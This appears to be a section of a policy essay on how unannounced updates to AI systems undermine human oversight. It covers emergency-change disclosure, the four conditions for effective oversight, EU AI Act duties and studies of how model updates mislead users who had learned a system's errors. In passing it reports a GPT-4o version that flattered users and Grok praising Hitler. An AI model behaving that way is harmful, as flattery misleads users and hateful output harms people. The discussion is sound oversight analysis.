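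The same is true when a system is already harming people. If OpenAI had been required to allow a 30-day evaluation period before withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o, a few businesses would have been protected from an unexpected change of tone, but millions of people would have been left with the flattery. When Grok was praising Hitler, a two-week test of its replacement would have kept the faulty version running, which no reasonable customer would have wanted.

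Delaying an update can do harm even when there is no emergency. Suppose a counselling service's chatbot gives 100 bad responses a day, and an update would prevent 65 to 80 per cent of them, the reduction OpenAI reported for its October 2025 update. If the service tested the update for 30 days before adopting it, its clients would receive 1,950 to 2,400 bad responses that the update would have prevented. A customer who pins an old model for years may also miss many repairs, each too small to justify switching models on its own. Those who want a right to refuse updates should consider these harms as well as the mistakes that testing would catch.

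These are strong arguments for changing some systems quickly, but weaker ones for doing so without notice. UN Regulation 156 has no general exception for security updates, but it doesn't delay them much because the manufacturer can tell the driver just before the update runs. A chatbot's vendor could show a line of text when a change takes effect. It can leave out details that would help an attacker and publish them once the vulnerability is fixed.

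### Acting first and disclosing soon afterwards

In ordinary change management, a few authorised people can approve an emergency change at once, and the usual review follows within days. Similarly, the FDA lets a manufacturer start correcting a device immediately to reduce a risk to health, but the manufacturer must report the correction within ten working days of starting it. AI vendors could accept a similar duty to report urgent changes after starting them, with a shorter deadline for changes that are easy to describe.

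Whether this is a good compromise depends on the details. The time limit should run from when the vendor makes the change. Under GSA's clause, it runs from when the vendor identifies a harmful effect. The vendor should have to state what it has not yet tested, along with the details that belong in any log entry. If it withholds information for security reasons, it should give a date for publishing that information.

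The contract also needs to define an emergency narrowly, for example as an active attack or serious harm already under way. Otherwise vendors will be tempted to use the exception for merely convenient changes. Anthropic had a real problem to solve when it lowered the default effort in Claude Code, but it could have given users a week's notice. Customers can watch for abuse by counting how often a vendor declares an emergency, since a vendor that does so every week is either running its service badly or stretching the definition.

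Emergency changes should also expire unless the vendor tests them properly, because temporary repairs are easy to forget. If Anthropic had set a fixed date to review its December 2024 workaround, for example, its engineers might have been quicker to find the fault it hid.

When a vendor discloses an update after deploying it, the customer still has to find any errors it has caused. If an emergency update had the same effect as the one in the regression example, it would introduce errors in 2 per cent of the association's repair requests. At 200 requests a day, about 28 would be sorted wrongly before a seven-day disclosure deadline, and four before a one-day deadline. The association can find them only if it has kept each request with its time and result. After seven days, it would have to re-sort all 1,400 requests to be sure that none of those sorted wrongly was a gas leak.

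## Whether oversight stays meaningful when systems change unannounced

The housing association relies on its staff to catch a gas leak that a new model has marked as routine. Many organisations and laws likewise rely on a person to check what an AI system proposes, and to correct or stop it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

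A human overseer needs causal power, which means that something she can do would make a difference. A stop button that isn't connected to anything gives her only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. She needs epistemic access, or enough knowledge of the system, its risks and the effects of stepping in to choose the right action, though this knowledge doesn't have to be perfect. She needs self-control, so that she can decide freely and keep her attention on the task. Nobody can oversee a fleet of self-driving cars well for long if watching it is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Finally, she needs fitting intentions, because someone who wants to keep certain applicants out of a university could do so by using the power to overrule its admissions software.

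Each condition is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the task. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) has since applied the same four conditions to designing overseers' jobs.

Sterz and colleagues also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. If a doctor could not have known that her diagnostic software had become unreliable, she was not morally responsible for preventing its mistake, even if she signed the diagnosis. A court might still hold her responsible, since legal definitions of responsibility vary. People's feelings seem to follow a similar pattern. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment on overseeing a drone in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker connection between their actions and the drone's crash.

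### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

Two articles of the EU's AI Act cover human oversight of high-risk systems. Article 14 specifies what providers' systems must allow an overseer to do, and Article 26 specifies whom deployers must appoint as overseers and how to equip them.

| Condition | What Article 14 requires | What Article 26 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The overseer can override or reverse the output and stop the system | Authority and support |
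| Epistemic access | The overseer can understand the system's capacities and limitations, detect malfunctions and interpret the output | Competence and training |
| Self-control | The overseer can decide not to use the system, and stays aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Nothing direct |
| Fitting intentions | Nothing direct | Nothing direct |

Article 14's list of what an overseer must be able to do doesn't mention updates. But an overseer who understands only last month's version of a system doesn't understand the current one, so a silent update that changes where the system fails is hard to reconcile with the article. A provider could reply that oversight measures only have to be "appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances". Sterz and colleagues criticise this part of the Act as vague and expect that courts will have to work out what effective oversight means.

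No court will do so soon, because neither article applies yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendments postponed sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems. Both articles are in those sections. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI covered by EU product-safety law, they start on 2 August 2028. Even then, they usually won't apply to an ordinary writing assistant, because it isn't a high-risk system.

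### The argument from lost knowledge

Silent changes and unnoticed deployments threaten oversight mainly by removing knowledge. The argument has four premises:

1. A person can oversee an AI system effectively only if she knows that it is in use and roughly where it fails.
2. She knew this before the change.
3. The change makes her knowledge wrong, and because the vendor is silent, she doesn't find out.
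4. Nobody else catches the failures that she now misses.

If all four are true, she still has the title of overseer and perhaps a stop button, but her oversight exists in name only.

The conclusion holds only for changes that affect where a system fails. The argument is simpler for an unnoticed deployment, because a doctor who doesn't know a language model drafted a letter has no reason to look for the mistakes language models make.

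### Better models and worse decisions

The best evidence that people's knowledge of a system can become harmful comes from an online game that Bansal and colleagues used to test updates. Workers judged whether boxes were defective, with advice from an AI assistant called Marvin. The researchers assigned the correct answers at random, so workers couldn't learn to judge the boxes themselves, only when to trust Marvin. Marvin's mistakes followed a rule, such as being wrong about every blue square. A worker who didn't trust Marvin could pay for the correct answer, which left her with no profit on that box.

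When Marvin was updated, one group got a more accurate version that was wrong about the same kind of box as before. Another group got a version that was wrong about only some of those boxes, such as small blue squares. A third group got the version that made new kinds of mistakes, which left workers worse off than if there had been no update.

The game's payments show how this can happen. A worker earns four cents for accepting good advice and loses 16 cents for accepting bad advice. Suppose Marvin is wrong about 20 of every 100 boxes, and she has learned to recognise all 20. She accepts the other 80 recommendations and earns $3.20. After the update Marvin is wrong about only 15 boxes, but they are all among the 80 on which she trusts it. She still accepts those 80 recommendations, earning $2.60 from the 65 that are right and losing $2.40 on the 15 that are wrong, which leaves her with 20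 cents. Had she known which boxes Marvin now got wrong, she could have earned $3.40.

Workers in the real experiment recovered some of their losses because they saw the result of each decision immediately. A doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, so an outdated belief about the software could last much longer. But she knows medicine, while the workers knew nothing about the boxes, so she can recognize and reject some bad advice. The experiment shows that the effect is real, but not how large it would be in a hospital.

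Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, then trained replacements on 5,000. Of the six replacements they tested, the best kept 76 per cent of its predecessor's correct answers, and the worst, which predicted hospital deaths, kept 40 per cent. These figures probably exaggerate the usual problem, because a 25-fold increase in data is a bigger change than most updates.

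Vendors can reduce it in training. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, the full version of the study, proposed adding a penalty for new errors:

L_c = L + λ × D

L is the usual measure of a model's errors, D counts errors only on cases that the old model got right, and λ sets how heavily those errors count. Initial increases in λ made updates more compatible and reduced accuracy only slightly, but reaching near-perfect compatibility reduced it more. A vendor can therefore choose to protect much of what users have learned.

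### Evidence from language models

Updates to language models also introduce new mistakes. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of small open models in the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. In the five updates they mainly studied, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points. The old versions solved between 121 and 296 of 500 short programming tasks, and the new versions failed 17 to 40 of the tasks the old ones had solved.

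Checking the cases where the old model had low confidence would have helped an overseer catch new mistakes on multiple-choice questions, because the mistakes were concentrated there. On programming tasks, the old model's confidence was a much weaker guide, and for some updates it was no better than guessing. An overseer who had learned which of the old model's programs to double-check could easily have been checking the wrong ones after an update.

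Sheng and Lu tested no people, so they showed only that language-model updates create the conditions for the effect in the game. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed five earlier experiments with 1,074 people. In the chess experiment, the researchers lowered the quality of the AI's advice partway through. Players' results fell sharply and then partly recovered, but the experiment lasted only ten more trials, too few to show whether they would recover fully.

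Even a change of tone may affect oversight a little. In *Rel-A.I* (2024), adding greetings to a model's replies made people see it as much warmer and somewhat more competent, and increased how often they relied on it by 1.68 per cent. A vendor that makes a chatbot friendlier could therefore make users slightly less critical of its answers without changing how accurate they are.

### Can people tell that a model has changed?

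A vendor's silence would matter less if overseers could recognise a new model from its behaviour. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested this with 252 people and two facial recognition models, from 2017 and 2021. In each of eight rounds, participants saw a portrait from the American Civil War and searched a randomly chosen model's suggestions for other photographs of the same person. After every round but the first, they judged whether the model had changed.

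The old model returned 378 candidates on average, while the new one returned 20 and ranked correct matches much higher. Despite this difference, participants were right in only 48.87 per cent of 1,764 comparisons, about as often as if they had guessed. Their reports were useless as a warning, because they reported a change in 57 per cent of the cases where the model had changed and in about 62 per cent of those where it had not.

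The hidden change still affected what they did. With the new model, their odds of declaring a match were 46 per cent higher, and they spent about 17 seconds less on each search. They found 63 per cent of the correct matches on the screen, compared with 56 per cent with the old model, and about 81 per cent of the matches they declared were correct with either model. The increase from 56 to 63 per cent understates the new model's benefit because it leaves out correct matches that the old model never displayed.

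Participants also rated the new model as more accurate on average, so they had some sense of quality even though they couldn't tell when the model changed. A regular user might do better than these paid newcomers, who saw a different face in almost every round. Users of GPT-4o and Grok noticed striking changes within days or hours. But the participants knew that the model might change and had to look for changes, whereas a busy doctor usually has no reason to ask whether the model has changed.

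### A clinician, an administrator and a regulator

A clinician who uses diagnostic software usually keeps her causal power after a silent update, because she can still ignore the software's advice, but she loses epistemic access. Like the doctor in Bansal and colleagues' example, she continues to trust the advice about patients for whom it has become unreliable.

Two of the inhibitors that Sterz and colleagues describe could make this worse. When a system has worked well for a long time, it is rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere, but after a silent update, the record of reliability they are relying on belongs to the old version. People may also hesitate to overrule a system if they have to justify it in a report. A clinician who feels the advice has become odd has little to write. If she knew the vendor had replaced the model on Monday, she would have a reason her colleagues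 could check.

A company's administrator can lose causal power even when the vendor tells her everything. She may know the date of the change and the new model's weaknesses, but she can't prevent or reverse the update if her contract gives her no right to refuse it or return to the old version. An off switch is close to a pseudo-option if the next update turns the feature back on. After a silent change, she may have the opposite problem, because she can switch the feature off but has no reason to if she doesn't know it changed. The European Parliament's technical staff avoided both problems by switching off AI features until they knew what data those features shared, but a company that depends on such features every day can't easily do the same.

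Sterz and colleagues had in mind people who watch a system at work, though they consider their definition broad enough for other roles. A regulator's staff may have strong legal powers and fully intend to use them, but they lack epistemic access because nothing public links the system in a vendor's safety tests to the one now in service. They may therefore be reviewing a report about a system that nobody uses any more. Their causal power can also fail because it comes too late. OpenAI released and withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o in less than a week, which is hardly enough time for an official to request the records.

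### Watching outcomes instead of versions

Critics of the argument can reply that an overseer does not need to know where a system fails. If she measures its results, she can see when they get worse, whichever version is running. Sterz and colleagues' definition supports this objection because it requires only enough knowledge to reduce the risk, and knowing that errors have suddenly risen may be enough.

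Outcome monitoring works well when results are frequent and arrive quickly. The housing association handles about 1,400 repair requests a week, and a plumber's visit soon shows whether the program sorted a request correctly. If an update raised the program's error rate from 8 to 12 per cent, the association would find about 168 errors a week instead of 112, far more than chance would explain.

A clinic would have a harder time detecting a harmful update. Suppose its software misses two of every 100 cancers, and an update doubles that to four. If the clinic sees 100 cancers a year, the update would cause two more misses a year on average, and the clinic might learn about them only when the patients returned much later. Even without the update, chance would produce four or more misses in about one year in seven. Monitoring also can't help the patients whose missed cancers reveal the problem.

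The objection is partly right. An overseer doesn't need a version number for its own sake, and for some work good records of results are more useful than any notice. But when failures are rare, slow to appear or irreversible, she has to know where to look before the results come in.

### Would anyone read the notice?

Another objection is that the vendor's silence doesn't keep the overseer ignorant if she would have ignored a notice anyway. Few people read licence agreements, and a doctor in an emergency department has more urgent work than reading release notes.

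People who do read a notice may not learn much from it. Mohanty and colleagues ran a second study with ten regular users of a website for identifying Civil War photographs. These users knew the site had added a new model and could switch between it and the old one. After two weeks, they had contradictory theories about how the models worked. Some thought the old one was slower, although both took the same time. They preferred the old model for 27 of 100 photographs and the new one for 54, and they chose both for the other 19.

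A better notice can help people judge an update. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), people corrected a software agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a small grid. After each of five rounds, the researchers offered them an updated agent that could be better or worse. One group received only a message that the agent had changed. Others watched the old and new agents play side by side, either on the same board, on a random one, or on the board where their scores differed most. People who saw the board with the largest score difference were significantly better at judging whether the update had helped or harmed, and less likely to assume that it had helped.

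These participants had trained the agent themselves and had nothing else to do, so the study doesn't show that a busy doctor would watch such a comparison, but it does suggest what to include in one. A hospital's vendor could show five patients for whom the old and new versions gave different advice. A doctor could read that in a minute and would learn more from it than from a page about "improvements".

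The objection is therefore strong against relying on notices to individual users, but much weaker against disclosure itself. One administrator can read a notice for 500 doctors and warn the ten it affects, but only if the vendor publishes one.

### The vendor as overseer

The vendor may catch failures that the local overseer misses. It knows exactly which version is running, can compare millions of conversations and can restore the old model. OpenAI's automated tools led it to withdraw a faulty o4-mini snapshot within days, though few of its customers could have diagnosed the problem. On the four conditions, a vendor has far more causal power over the model than any customer and knows more about how it works.

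But the vendor usually knows less about the consequences. The vendor of a triage system may see that the model now recommends fewer urgent appointments without knowing whether patients became sicker. It also can't decide that the advice is wrong for a particular patient. Its tests can miss an important fault, as OpenAI's did with the GPT-4o update that flattered users. Even a vendor acting in good faith may have mixed motives, since a change that harms some customers may save money or please others. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a recruiter who must invite the best candidates and also oversee the fairness of the software that selects them.

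Vendors can do much of the technical oversight themselves, and they are clearly better than their customers at overseeing faults in their own servers. They can't replace a person who knows the case and can overrule the system on the spot. Even a careful vendor would oversee its system better if its customers knew when to look for problems, because they could report failures that its tests didn't cover.

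### Was human oversight ever effective?

The broadest objection is that overseers never had the knowledge that a silent change supposedly destroys. Ben Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world and argued in 2022 that laws rely on human oversight without good evidence that people can provide it. Sterz and colleagues, discussing this criticism, say such requirements may even legitimise flawed systems. It is also ironic to ask people to oversee software that organisations bought because it was supposed to outperform them.

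Much of the evidence supports Green. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output instead of checking it, in medical diagnosis and other AI-assisted decisions. In one randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct the AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. A silent update can't worsen a clerk's oversight if she already approves every recommendation without reading it.

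The objection doesn't always hold. Sterz and colleagues describe the research as mixed and cite cases in which people did catch the errors of automated systems. The workers in Bansal and colleagues' game also learned when to distrust Marvin, which is why the update could hurt them. In general, a silent change does the most damage to oversight when the overseers have learned how a system fails, and those are the overseers an organisation most needs to avoid misleading.

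Green's remedy also depends on knowing about changes. He wanted institutions to show that people can oversee a particular system before relying on them to do it. Suppose a hospital tests this and finds that its doctors catch 70 per cent of the software's errors. That figure applies to those doctors using that version of the software. If an update replaces obvious errors with plausible ones, the doctors may catch only 30 per cent, and the hospital will not repeat the test unless it knows the software has changed.
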